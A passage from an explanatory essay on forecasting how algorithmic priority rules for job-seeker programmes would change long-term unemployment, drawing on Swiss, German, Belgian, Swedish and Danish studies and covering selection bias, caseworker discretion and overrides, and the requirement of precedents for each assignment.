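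They also fitted two versions with fairness constraints. Statistical parity requires the score to be independent of gender, so that women and men are equally likely to count as high-risk. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who actually become long-term unemployed. The unconstrained score put women above the cut-off more often than men, with a gap of 11.6 percentage points, which the parity constraint reduced to 4.1. Among people who became long-term unemployed, the gap was 17.3 points, and the equal-opportunity constraint reduced it to 4.4.

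Each score produces two priority lists. The Flemish-style list starts with the person at the highest risk and works down. The Austrian-style list starts with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, again from the top down, and puts everybody else behind them in random order. (The real Austrian system used two prediction models and fixed cut-offs, so the resemblance is loose.)

The simulation then goes down the list and fills the places that existed in 2003. In one version, each person gets the programme with the best estimated effect for them among those with places left. In the other, each person gets one of the available programmes at random. Zezulka and Genin treat these versions as the upper and lower bounds of what caseworkers might achieve with the scores, although a caseworker could in principle do worse than chance. The forecast for a rule is the average of everyone's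 estimated risk under the option they get. In Theorem 1, the first factor comes from the forest, the second from the people in the simulation, and the third from the list and the places.

### What the simulation found

| Rule | Overall | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, as observed | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| *Existing places, best estimated programme* | | | | |
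| Flemish-style | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Flemish-style, statistical parity | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 |
| Flemish-style, equal opportunity | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Austrian-style | 38.6% | 40.5% | 37.1% | 3.4 |
| *Existing places, random programme* | | | | |
| Flemish-style | 40.0% | 42.1% | 38.5% | 3.6 |
| Austrian-style | 40.2% | 42.3% | 38.5% | 3.7 |
| *Five times as many places, best estimated programme* | | | | |
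| Flemish-style | 34.6% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Flemish-style, equal opportunity | 34.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |
| Austrian-style | 34.6% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 1.2 |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates, so some differ by a tenth of a point from the difference between the two columns.)

The two priority rules are equally efficient, which counts against the hawks' position. The rules had to tie in the 2023 toy model, but the Swiss effects vary widely from person to person, so the tie here is an empirical result. The doves' rule also leaves a slightly smaller gap between women and men. In a finer breakdown, it narrows the gap most among married foreign nationals, who tend to have the worst outcomes, while the Austrian-style rule does slightly better for groups with better prospects.

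The fairness constraints shift the benefits between women and men. Women are at higher risk in these data, so an unconstrained score moves more of them to the front of the queue. A constrained score understates their risk and divides the good places about equally between women and men. Compared with the unconstrained score, the equal-opportunity version leaves about 70 more women and 70 fewer men long-term unemployed, out of 32,148 people. At existing capacity, it makes the gender gap in long-term unemployment slightly wider than it was before the reform. With five times as many places, the unconstrained score nearly closes the gap, while the constrained one still leaves 3 points.

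Zezulka and Genin also say in their abstract that the constraints undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall, but their tables do not support this. Although the constraints change who benefits, the overall rate at existing capacity is 38.6% with or without them. With five times as many places, the rate under the Flemish-style rule is a tenth of a percentage point lower with the constraints than without them.

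The largest redistribution is by citizenship, although no rule targets it. Under the Flemish-style rule with the best estimated programmes, the long-term unemployment rate falls from 51.5% to 44.6% among foreign nationals but only from 35.7% to 35.1% among Swiss citizens. About 800 of the roughly 900 people whom the new rule would keep out of long-term unemployment are foreign nationals, so a director who looked only at the gender gap would miss most of the reform's effect.

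The fivefold scenario would have 41,815 places, more than the number of people in the simulation. The improvement comes mainly from the small, effective programmes, with vocational and computer courses growing from 869 places to 4,345. The calculation assumes that these courses would work as well at the larger size.

### How much of the gain depends on individual estimates

Based on a rough calculation with the average effects, if the service closed the job-search and employment programmes and changed nothing else, about 207 fewer people would become long-term unemployed, which would lower the rate by 0.6 points. The simulation predicts a drop of 2.8 points with the same number of places in each programme. Most of the predicted gain must therefore come from differences between people in how well each programme suits them, and these differences are much harder to estimate than averages.

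Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they do not account for the uncertainty in these estimates, and that quantifying it is still an open problem for such methods. Even the uncertainty they report for the averages looks far too small. They give the average effect of vocational training a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. But the two halves of the data together contain only 858 vocational trainees, and even the raw long-term unemployment rate of 858 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points. They seem to have treated each person's estimate as correct and measured only the uncertainty from averaging the estimates over 32,148 people.

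The comparison with the old rule also has a problem, because the 41.4% is an observed rate and all the other figures are averages of estimated risks. With random programmes, the new rules fill the same places as the old one, yet the forecast is already 1.2 to 1.4 points lower. For that drop to be real, the average place would have to reduce risk by about 5 points more than it did under the old rule, simply because it goes to people higher on the list. This could happen if programmes help people with poor prospects much more than others, but the estimated risks could also be slightly too low overall. Zezulka and Genin could distinguish the two explanations by applying their estimates to caseworkers' actual assignments and checking whether the result is 41.4%, but their tables don't include this figure. The comparisons among the new rules don't have this problem, because they all use the same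 estimates.

### Choosing and scoring with the same estimates

In the version that assigns each person to the programme with the best estimate, the simulation uses the person's seven estimated risks to choose the programme, then uses the estimate for that programme as the forecast. Using the same estimates twice makes the forecast too optimistic, even if every estimate is right on average.

Suppose the small job service offers two courses, and either would give a person with a patchy record a 40% risk of long-term unemployment. The analyst does not know this. Each of her estimates is either 5 points too low or 5 points too high, with equal probability and independently of the other. She picks the course with the lower estimate. There are four equally likely cases:

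| Estimate for course A | Estimate for course B | Estimate for the course she picks | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| 35% | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| 45% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| 45% | 45% | 45% | 40% |

On average she forecasts a risk of 37.5%, but the service then observes 40%. The course lowers the risk by 20 points, as before, but she forecast a reduction of 22.5 points. The error grows with the number of courses she can choose from. With six equally good courses, at least one estimate is almost always too low, and the average forecast drops to 35.2%.

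The bias is largest when the options are nearly equal and the estimates are noisy. If one course were truly 20 points better than the other, errors of 5 points would never change the choice, and the forecast would be right on average. Similarly, if the service gives its scarce places to the people with the largest estimated gains, it will favour those whose gains it has overestimated.

Splitting the data in two, as Zezulka and Genin do, would help if they used one half to choose the programmes and the other to evaluate those choices. The analyst in the example could make fresh estimates for the courses she had picked, and these would average 40%. In the Swiss study, Zezulka and Genin fit the forest on one half and use its estimates in the other both to choose programmes and to evaluate the choices, so the forest's errors enter twice. A better forecast would keep the same choices but evaluate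 them with the doubly robust scores of the people in the second half, which include those people's own outcomes. This forecast would be noisy, because so few of those people took the programmes chosen for them, but it would not systematically overstate the new rule's benefit.

The published results put some limit on the size of this bias. Forecasts for random assignment don't have it, because random assignment involves no picking. Picking the best programme improves on random assignment by 1.4 points under the Flemish-style rule and 1.6 under the Austrian-style one. Some of that gain is fairly safe, since avoiding job-search programmes requires only a good estimate of their average effect. The rest, perhaps one point, could be partly or wholly due to the bias. The bias may be small, though, because a forest averages over similar people, which reduces the errors. With five times as many places,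 picking adds 3.7 points, so correspondingly more of the forecast is in doubt.

### Other reallocations on paper

Economists have run similar exercises with records from Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. Michael Lechner co-authored all four studies described here and developed the causal forest estimator they use, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

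*Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) covers about 300,000 people in Germany who were on means-tested benefits at the end of 2009, most of them long-term unemployed. The programmes were job-search training, help with obstacles to employment, and private placement services. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) uses Swiss records from 2014 and 2015 and analyses permanent and temporary residents separately. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 2003 data as Zezulka and Genin. The table shows the best result from each study.

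| Study | Outcome | Old rule | Existing places | More places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zezulka and Genin | Long-term unemployment | 41.4% | 38.6% | 34.6% (fivefold) |
| Goller and colleagues | Days in regular work over three years | 171 | 178 | 222 (no limit) |
| Mascolo and colleagues, permanent residents | Months in work in the third year | 9.04 | 9.15 | 9.52 (no limit) |
| Bearth and colleagues | Months in work out of 31 | 14.5 | – | 18.2 (no limit) |

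The impressive figures are all in the last column, and most of the improvement there has little to do with matching people to programmes. Under the old German rule, 16% of people were in one of the three programmes, while the rule that yields 222 days puts almost everyone in one. Based on the average effects, sending everybody to the placement services would already produce about 210 days. In the later Swiss study, the unlimited rule gives 99.7% of permanent residents a temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the pay of people who accept a job below their benefit level. In the 2003 data, where only 1.4% of people had taken a computer course, giving everyone one yields 17.9 months of work, compared with 18.2 when each person gets their own best programme.

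With only the existing programme places, the gains shrank to 7 days over three years in Germany and about 3 days in a year in Switzerland. Goller and colleagues also tried policy trees, short sequences of questions about a person that lead to a programme assignment, because caseworkers can understand and check them. The trees reached 172 to 174 days. For permanent residents in Switzerland, a tree with three levels of questions gained less than one day a year. For temporary residents, the trees did slightly worse than the caseworkers.

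Mascolo and colleagues evaluated their rules on people whose records they had not used to build them, to reduce what they call "optimistic bias". If part of a tree's apparent gain over the caseworkers was noise, we would expect it to do better than them on the original people but could see it do worse on new ones. Bearth and colleagues also hold back a fifth of their sample. However, they still measure a rule's value by averaging estimated outcomes, so the problem of choosing and scoring with the same estimates remains for the rule that gives each person the programme with the best estimated outcome.

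The German study suggests how serious that problem could be. For five of the six combinations of programme and gender, the average standard error of an individual's estimated effect is larger than the spread of the estimates across people. For men in job-search training, for example, the standard error is 18.7 days and the spread is 17.4. Much of the apparent variation in who benefits could therefore be error. Goller and colleagues respond with a version that reassigns only people whose estimated gain is statistically significant, which yields 209 days instead of 222. This removes many doubtful reassignments, but an estimate that passes a significance test is still more likely to be too high than too low, so 209 may be optimistic too. That figure also depends on extra capacity, since it requires 76% of people to be in a programme.

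The Belgian gain is much larger as a percentage, but that percentage presumably covers only the people in programmes. Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, analysed about 60,000 people who had lost their jobs in Flanders between late 2014 and mid-2016. They found that reassigning people to the existing places could increase time in employment over 30 months by nearly 20% and reduce time in unemployment by 8%. A policy tree kept 70% or 80% of the gain (the abstract and the introduction give different figures). The 20% can't be an average over all job seekers. People worked 16 months on average without a programme, so a 20% increase would be about 3 months each. Since only 6% of the people analysed were in a programme, each place would have to add more than 50 months of work within a 30-month period. The gain for the service as a whole would therefore be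 much smaller than 20%. Cockx and colleagues also mention concerns about overfitting, meaning that a rule may have adapted to chance features of the data.

Despite these doubts, studies repeatedly find that caseworkers' assignments are about as good as random ones. In Germany both give 171 days, and in the later Swiss data they give 9.04 and 9.02 months respectively. Studies also repeatedly find that immigrants tend to gain more than others, particularly recent arrivals in Flanders who speak little Dutch and permanent residents of Switzerland from outside the European Union. This fits the large reduction among foreign nationals in Zezulka and Genin's simulation.

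The effects of particular programmes look less dependable. In the 2003 data, computer courses are among the best options. Mascolo and colleagues group them with language and other training courses, and find no effect on permanent residents' employment in the third year. The outcomes and groupings differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Bearth and colleagues suggest that computer courses were valuable in 2003 because employers increasingly wanted basic computer skills. If so, a service that used the 2003 estimates ten years later would have expanded computer courses when they were no longer valuable.

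### The premises behind all five studies

All five studies rely on unconfoundedness. Cockx and colleagues, Goller and colleagues and Mascolo and colleagues tested it with placebo analyses. Goller and colleagues estimated the "effect" of programmes that began in 2010 on employment in 2008, which should be zero. It was close to zero for the three programmes in their study. They dropped a fourth, short internships in companies, after finding an apparent gain of 15 days for men and 9 for women. The gain probably arose because the companies had a say in choosing the interns. Passing a placebo test does not prove that there are no hidden differences between participants and others.

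The studies also need every programme they compare to include people of every kind. This is stricter than No Unprecedented Decisions, which concerns only the options that a particular new rule would use. When some people have no comparable counterparts in another programme, researchers usually exclude them. Mascolo and colleagues dropped 5% of permanent and 12% of temporary residents for this reason, so their forecasts do not cover the whole pool.

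Each study relies on No Feedback, without much discussion, when it averages over the people in its old records as though the same people would register under the new rule. It relies on Stable CATE when it applies an estimated outcome to the new allocation. Stable CATE requires, among other things, that nobody's outcome depends on which programmes others receive. Goller and colleagues and Mascolo and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the programmes are small relative to the labour market. That argument suits reassigning existing places better than giving 99.7% of job seekers a wage subsidy.

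## What caseworkers know and how they use the scores

Every study in the previous section assumes that the records contain whatever guided the caseworkers' choices. But caseworkers meet people face to face and may notice things that aren't in the records. If they used this knowledge under the old rule, the estimated effects may be wrong. And if they can overrule the score under the new rule, they may use such knowledge again, which could make the forecast wrong even if the estimated effects are correct.

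### When the motivated get the course

Unconfoundedness requires that, for every programme d, the probability P(Yᵈ = y | a, x, D = d′) is the same for every d′. Among people with the same covariates, those who took the course and those who did not must therefore have had the same risk if neither group had taken it, and the same risk if both had. Caseworkers may still favour women or people with steady records, because the data include both facts. They may also act on something unrecorded, such as the day a place came free, if it does not affect the outcome. The assumption fails when something unrecorded influences both the choice and the outcome.

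Suppose 100 of the 400 people with patchy records in the small job service are unusually motivated. Caseworkers can tell who they are, and choose only from this group when filling the 50 places that go to people with patchy records.

| Patchy records | Motivated | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 300 |
| Took the course under the old rule | 50 | 0 |
| Long-term unemployed without the course | 48% | 62% |
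| Long-term unemployed with the course | 40% | 54% |

The records look the same as before. Of the 50 trained people, 20 became long-term unemployed, and of the 350 untrained people, 24 + 186 = 210 did. The analyst again sees rates of 40% and 60% and infers an effect of 20 points. The true effect is 8 points, and the other 12 come from differences between the people who were trained and those who weren't. When the new rule gives 200 places by lottery to people with patchy records, the rate among everyone with a patchy record is 54.5%, not 50%. Overall long-term unemployment was forecast to fall from 39.5% to 38%, but it rises to 39.8%.

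The estimate can also be wrong about the people the new rule adds even if it is right about past participants. Suppose everyone with a patchy record has a 60% risk without the course, and the course lowers it to 40% for the motivated and does nothing for the others. The records are still the same, and the course did lower its past participants' risk by 20 points. But 150 of the 200 new places go to people it doesn't help, and the overall rate rises to 41%. The director couldn't tell from these records alone which of the situations she is in.

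If caseworkers send people with hidden difficulties to a programme, the bias can instead make the programme look worse than it is. This might explain part of the apparent harm from Swiss job-search programmes.

### The defence of the Swiss records

Zezulka and Genin call Unconfoundedness their strongest assumption. They defend it by pointing to the detail in the Swiss data, which describe each job seeker's history, the caseworker, and the caseworker's view of the job seeker's prospects. Information about the caseworker matters because a caseworker who often assigns training may also be a better counsellor. An analyst who ignored this could credit the training with the effect of the counselling.

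Caseworkers rated people's employability from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.92 among people with no programme and between 1.83 and 1.98 in each of the six programmes, so by their own ratings, caseworkers did not reserve training for the most employable. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only three values on the scale, people who all received a 2 could still differ greatly.

Another possible defence is that caseworkers can't be using much hidden knowledge, because the German and Swiss studies found that they do no better than a lottery. *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?* (Lechner and Smith) found the same for Swiss assignments from 1998, according to *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009).

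This defence is circular, because the comparison assumes Unconfoundedness. In the version of the example where the course helps only the motivated, the caseworkers pick 50 people who each gain 20 points, which prevents 10 cases of long-term unemployment. A lottery for the same 50 places among all 400 would reach only 12 or 13 motivated people and prevent about 2.5 cases.

The analyst, however, believes that everyone with a patchy record gains 20 points, so she estimates that the lottery prevents 10 cases too. She concludes that the caseworkers' skill adds nothing, although they prevent four times as many cases as the lottery does.

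There are independent reasons to doubt that caseworkers know much about effects. Behncke and colleagues point out that each caseworker sees few clients and often doesn't learn what happens to them after they leave the register. Caseworkers also have different aims. In a Swiss survey, about 40% named improving the client's personal situation as their main goal for people with low qualifications, 35% named lasting reintegration and 25% rapid reintegration. However, a caseworker who can't tell whom a course will help may still be able to tell who will find work without it, and that is enough to bias the estimates, as the first version of the example shows.

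### What caseworkers do not write down

Direct evidence of hidden knowledge comes from a job centre in the Danish capital region, where Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed seven caseworkers over seven months for *We Would Never Write That Down*. Danish law sorted recipients of cash benefits into two main groups, those ready to work ("2.2") and those who first needed other measures ("2.3"). The caseworkers found these groups too crude and added their own labels, such as "light" 2.3 for someone who might manage a part-time job with the right support and "heavy" 2.3 for someone who probably would not.

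The caseworkers shared these labels in conversation but kept them out of the files. Clients have a right to read their files, and the caseworkers thought the labels would hurt them, mislead outsiders and stick after a person had changed. The labels still affected which services clients received. One caseworker who ran a course on job skills invited only "the best 2.3's", because they were the most likely to become ready for work. An analyst with the centre's records would see that the 2.3s who took the course did well and that those who did not take it did worse.

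The official categories also had errors. Moving someone to 2.3 required medical or other documents, so caseworkers sometimes left people in 2.2 even though they considered them unfit for work. One such man had not had a job for eight years.

His case also shows why the problem may be smaller than it looks. A long absence from work is in the records, and an analyst who adjusts for it captures part of what caseworkers mean by "heavy". Unconfoundedness fails only to the extent that the labels predict outcomes among people whose records are alike. Petersen and colleagues did not measure this, and a study of seven caseworkers in one Danish office can't show how Swiss caseworkers behaved in 2003. But the study undermines the assumption that richer databases will eventually contain everything relevant, because the caseworkers had moral reasons for leaving this information out.

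### Estimating effects when the choice depends on hidden knowledge

Economists can sometimes estimate effects without assuming Unconfoundedness. The approach comes from James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil, and Trinh (2026), in *Endogenous Selection and Spillovers*, extends it. Imagine that caseworkers rank everyone with the same covariates x by who should get the course first. Let V be a person's position in that ranking, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. If the propensity is p, the course goes to the people with V up to p. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among people at one position:

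MTE(x, v) = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x, V = v].

Under Unconfoundedness, the MTE is the same at every position v and equals the CATE. If caseworkers put those who gain most first, the MTE falls as v grows.

A reform that changes the propensities from p_old(x) to p_new(x), but lets caseworkers keep choosing by the same ranking, affects only the people between the two cut-offs. The change in the outcome rate is

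new rate − old rate = Σ P(x) · ∫ MTE(x, v) dv, with v running from p_old(x) to p_new(x).

Dividing this difference by the change in the share of people treated, Σ P(x) · [p_new(x) − p_old(x)], gives the policy-relevant treatment effect, which is the average effect per additional participant. In the small job service, the overall share stays at 20%, so the change for the service as a whole is zero. The director can't divide by zero and would use the undivided difference.

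For people with patchy records alone, the propensity rises from 12.5% to 50%. Suppose the course lowers the risk by 20 points for the first person in the ranking, and this benefit falls steadily to zero at the middle and stays there. The benefit averaged 17.5 points for the old participants, but it averages only 7.5 for those the reform adds. If caseworkers fill the new places, the group's rate falls by 0.375 × 7.5 = 2.8 points, from 57.5% to 54.7%.

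Estimating the MTE requires an instrument, something that changes a person's chance of getting the course but has no other connection with the outcome. The caseworker a person happens to meet can serve as one. Suppose job seekers with patchy records are randomly assigned to two caseworkers, and the first sends 12.5% of them on the course while the second sends 50%. If 57.5% of the first caseworker's clients become long-term unemployed and 54.7% of the second's, training an extra 37.5% of clients has lowered the rate by 2.8 points. Dividing 2.8 by 0.375 gives an average reduction of about 7.5 points among the people whom only the second caseworker would send.

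This reasoning replaces Unconfoundedness with other demanding assumptions. The caseworker must affect outcomes only through the choice of programme, which is doubtful when the caseworker also gives advice and imposes sanctions. The two caseworkers must also rank people in the same order. If one puts the motivated first and the other puts the neediest first, the calculation mixes gains and losses for different people. This is a real concern because caseworkers in the Swiss survey had different aims. The potential outcomes and the ranking must also not change with the policy, so the method still needs an assumption very like Stable CATE.

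The method is also more useful when a service adds places and leaves the choice to caseworkers than when it automates the choice. A lottery or an automatic score doesn't use the caseworkers' ranking, so its effect depends on the MTE at every position from 0 to 1. In the example, the MTE averages only 5 points over the whole range, and a lottery for the 200 places would lower the group's rate only slightly, from 57.5% to 57.2%. To predict this, the analyst would need some caseworkers who train almost nobody and others who train almost everybody.

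Trinh's extension lets a person's outcome depend on other people's treatment. A person's exposure is the weighted share of their neighbours who get the treatment, and both potential outcomes can vary with it. A new policy then has a direct effect on people whose own treatment changes and a spillover effect on everyone whose exposure changes. Trinh applies the model to Opportunity Zones, a US programme that designates certain areas for investment incentives. Areas with more to gain from designation were more likely to receive it, and neighbouring areas benefited little. Expanding the programme would bring smaller direct gains and eventually losses. To use the model, a job service would have to know in advance whose treatment affects whom, for example which job seekers compete for the same vacancies.

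### Swiss caseworkers with predicted effects

The last factor in Theorem 1, P_post(d | a, x), depends on what caseworkers do with a score. In 2005, Behncke and colleagues tested this in 21 Swiss employment offices. Within each office, they randomly chose which regular caseworkers got access to a new prediction system.

The system predicted how many months each job seeker would spend in stable employment over the next year under each of six to eight options. A caseworker might see 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The system also marked which options were statistically among the best, and updated its predictions every two weeks. Caseworkers were free to choose. Behncke and colleagues computed the same predictions for the control group's clients, without showing them to anyone, to check how often caseworkers would have agreed with the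 system by coincidence.

Access made no difference to how often caseworkers' choices matched the predictions. In both groups, the caseworker's choice over the next 90 days matched the top prediction for 12% of job seekers and one of the options marked as best for 29%. Picking at random from six to eight options would match the top prediction between 12.5% and 17% of the time.

Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of their job seekers, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. Low use was only part of the explanation, though. Behncke and colleagues used the random division as an instrument to estimate the effect of opening a prediction, and found no sign that doing so made caseworkers more likely to follow it. They suggest that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more, or feared that the system would later restrict their freedom. Similar fears among staff in Canada had helped to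 stop a comparable system before anyone tried it in the field.

The experiment was an old pilot with no reward for following the advice, but it is still highly relevant because the caseworkers received predicted outcomes under each option rather than risk scores. Genin and Zezulka recommend giving caseworkers this kind of information. It may well be the right information for the decision, but a service can't assume caseworkers will act on it. If caseworkers in the small job service behaved like the Swiss ones, long-term unemployment would stay at 39.5%.

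A service can avoid this uncertainty by making the rule binding. In the United States, a system introduced in 1994 ranks benefit recipients by their predicted probability of using up their benefits, and refers them to services from the top of the list until the places run out. The service then largely knows the new propensities in advance, but it can't use whatever useful knowledge its caseworkers have.

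### Swedish caseworkers who overrule an algorithm

In Sweden, an algorithm recommends either independent job search or a programme, depending on a person's predicted chance of finding work. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers on people who became unemployed in 2022. Job seekers booked a time without knowing whom they would meet, so chance largely determined their caseworker. The caseworkers assigned people to one option or the other but did not provide the help themselves, which removes one of the usual objections to using caseworkers as an instrument.

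If programmes go to the people with the worst prospects, those left to search alone should find work easily. Rambjer therefore compared the employment rate among people whom caseworkers left to search alone with the estimated rate if caseworkers had followed every recommendation. The actual rate was 1.3 percentage points lower, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Departures from the recommendations also lowered employment overall. The algorithm itself was not especially accurate, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

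The caseworkers had some skill at predicting. Sweden required them to give a reason when they departed from a recommendation of job-search assistance, and when they left someone to search alone because they thought the person had good prospects, they did better than random assignment. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were partly pursuing other goals. For example, the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects warranted, and caseworkers responded by assigning more programmes to Swedish natives. This reduced employment among natives and did not change it among immigrants.

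The comparison depends on an extrapolation, because nobody observed what would have happened if every caseworker had always followed the algorithm. Caseworkers also had limited freedom, since they needed a committee's approval to place someone in job-search assistance against the recommendation. Still, their departures from the recommendations clearly formed a pattern. A forecast that assumed full compliance would have been too optimistic about employment and wrong about how programme places were split between immigrants and natives. Evidence from other services is mixed. Rambjer cites Grimon and Mills (2025), in which combining human and algorithmic judgement improved outcomes in social services.

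### How overrides affect the forecast

Overrides can break Unconfoundedness after a reform even if it held before. Suppose caseworkers in the small job service used to hand out places as they came free, without regard to motivation. The estimates of 60% and 40% for people with patchy records are then correct. Under the new rule, caseworkers receive a list of 200 randomly chosen names and may replace some of them, so they start to think about who deserves a place.

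Suppose also that all 400 people have a 60% risk without the course, and that the course lowers it to 25% for the 100 motivated people and to 45% for the other 300. The average risk with the course is then 40%, as estimated. The result of the reform depends on how caseworkers use their discretion.

| Who gets the 200 places | Rate, patchy records | Rate overall |
|---|---|---|
| The people on the list | 50% | 38% |
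| All 100 motivated people and 100 others | 47.5% | 37% |
| 200 of the others, as the neediest | 52.5% | 39% |

The propensity is 50% in every row, so Theorem 1 gives a forecast of 38% each time. Even though the old records were sound and the number of places was right, the forecast can be off by a percentage point in either direction.

Hidden knowledge does not always have this effect. Suppose the course lowers everyone's risk by 20 points, and that without it the risk is 48% for motivated people and 64% for the others. If caseworkers again train all the motivated people and 100 others, 36% of trained people and 64% of untrained people become long-term unemployed. The forecast for each of these groups is off by four points, but the errors cancel and the total is still 50%. After a reform, overrides based on who is at risk therefore don't distort the forecast for the whole group, but overrides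 based on who will benefit can.

Even harmless overrides bias comparisons made from the new records, however. An analyst who compared trained with untrained people after this reform would find a difference of 28 points, when the true effect is 20, and would then overstate the benefit of any further expansion. A service can avoid this error if it stores the original list alongside the caseworkers' changes and compares people according to that list, which was drawn up by chance.

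### Best and random assignment as bounds

Zezulka and Genin give a range for long-term unemployment when caseworkers see the scores, from 38.6% with the best available programmes to about 40% with random ones, but neither figure is really a bound.

Caseworkers can do worse than random, as those who chose the neediest in the last table did. They can also do better than the "best" assignment, because it is best only according to the recorded covariates. Even on those covariates, the simulation does not find the best overall allocation, because it serves people one at a time in order of priority. Suppose that one vocational place and one computer place remain. The first person would gain 12 points from the vocational course and 11 from the computer course, while the second would gain 20 from the vocational course and 2 from the computer course. The simulation gives the first person the vocational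 place, for a total gain of 14 points, although swapping the places would yield 31.

The range also omits the case where caseworkers ignore the scores, as they did in the Swiss experiment. Long-term unemployment would then stay at the observed 41.4%, which is worse than in either simulated case. Errors in the estimated risks may explain part of that gap. Zezulka and Genin could widen the range by adding a simulation in which each person gets the worst available programme, but caseworkers' hidden knowledge could still put the result outside it.

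### Whether anyone can anticipate the reaction

In their 2025 slides, Genin and Zezulka themselves doubt that reactions to predictions are stable enough to anticipate reliably. They are arguing against choosing predictions for their effect on the people who read them. In their invented example, caseworkers in Vienna reserve good courses for people at high risk, while those in Graz reserve them for people at moderate risk. To narrow the gender gap, the modellers label more unemployed women in Graz as moderate risks. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted. They suspect that the scores are now too low, so they give the places to people labelled low-risk, who are more often men.

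The doubt also applies to Theorem 1, which requires a prediction of how caseworkers will react. Genin and Zezulka say in the same slides that the effects of a prediction about an individual are "(somewhat) easier to anticipate". The two statements are compatible if caseworkers become unpredictable only when someone tries to manipulate them. But the Swiss caseworkers received honest predictions and still did not respond as the designers had hoped. Honest predictions may prevent the kind of breakdown in the Graz example, but an analyst still would not know how often caseworkers will follow the advice.

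The doubt seems justified when a service introduces an optional score and has no experience of how its caseworkers use one. It is much weaker when the rule is binding or the service has run a trial. The Swiss experiment took only 90 days after a prediction to establish whether caseworkers had followed it, whereas long-term unemployment takes a year to observe. A service could therefore give the score to a random half of its caseworkers, measure the new propensities within a few months, and use them in the forecast before extending the rule to everyone. It would have to measure them again later, since caseworkers may treat a permanent system differently from a pilot.

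## No unprecedented decisions: has this kind of person had this programme before?

A service may know exactly whom a new rule will train and still be unable to forecast the result. Theorem 1 requires that, for every assignment the new rule makes, some people with the same covariates received the same programme in the past. The No Unprecedented Decisions condition guarantees this.

### Which precedents a forecast needs

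Statisticians usually require a stronger condition called full overlap, also known as positivity or common support, which means that every kind of person had some chance of getting each option. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, list it among the assumptions behind the average treatment effect, which compares treating everybody with treating nobody. A forecast for one rule needs precedents only for the assignments that rule would make. Suppose the small job service had never given its course to anyone with a steady record. Nobody could then estimate the course's average effect on all job seekers, but the forecast of 38% would still hold, because the new rule doesn't train people with steady records either.

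The condition also applies to decisions to give someone no programme. A hospital that sent asthmatics with pneumonia home would be doing something its physicians had almost never done. The same is true of a job service that stops helping a group it has always helped.

A new programme always violates the condition, because everyone's probability of receiving it under the old rule was zero. Zezulka and Genin therefore limit their result to changes in who gets the existing programmes. A new combination, such as the course followed by a wage subsidy, is also unprecedented if nobody has had both. A redesigned course that keeps its old name appears to meet the condition, but the old outcomes come from a different course.

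### A course that no woman has taken

Zezulka and Genin illustrate a violation with a programme that had no women in it before the reform. Suppose all 200 places in the small job service used to go to men, 150 with steady records and 50 with patchy ones. Under the new rule, a lottery allocates the places among the 250 women and 150 men with patchy records, so about 125 women will take the course. The service's past data show how 50 men with patchy records did on the course, but include no women who took it.

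An analyst could avoid this problem by leaving gender out of the covariates. The data then include people with patchy records who took the course, and the forecast is 38% again. But she is now using men's outcomes to predict women's, which is fine only if gender makes no difference among people with the same work record. If it does, Unconfoundedness fails instead, because gender influenced both who got the course and how they did.

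If she keeps gender in, she can still calculate a range. Call a combination of covariates and programme unprecedented if the new rule uses it and the old rule never did. The rate for group a is then

P_post(Y = 1 | a) = K + Σ q(x, d) · P_pre(x | a) · P_post(d | a, x),

where K is the part of Theorem 1's sum that has precedents, the remaining sum runs over the unprecedented combinations, and q(x, d) is the unknown outcome rate in each. Since the outcome is yes or no, q lies between 0 and 1. Setting every q to 0 gives the lowest possible rate, K, and setting every q to 1 gives the highest. The width of the range is therefore

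Σ P_pre(x | a) · P_post(d | a, x),

which is the share of the group that the new rule puts in unprecedented combinations. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, derive this range for policies in general and trace it to the economist Charles Manski. It assumes nothing about the missing outcomes, although it still relies on the other four premises.

For women in the example, K is 30 points, 15 from those with steady records and 15 from untrained women with patchy ones. A quarter of all women are in the unprecedented combination, so the overall rate for women will be between 30% and 55%. Before the reform it was 45%, so the director can't tell whether the reform will help women or hurt them. If she assumes that the course never raises anyone's risk, the top of the range falls to 45%, but she has assumed most of what she wanted to find out. The Swiss job-search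 programmes seem to increase long-term unemployment, which is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

### Strict cut-offs, old and new

A strict cut-off in the new rule does not harm the forecast. In the 2023 toy model, the Flemish-style rule trains everyone with care duties and nobody else, and the forecast is still exact because the old rule trained a random 40% of every kind of person. But if the old rule had a strict cut-off, each kind of person either always got the programme or never did, so any change is unprecedented for everyone it affects.

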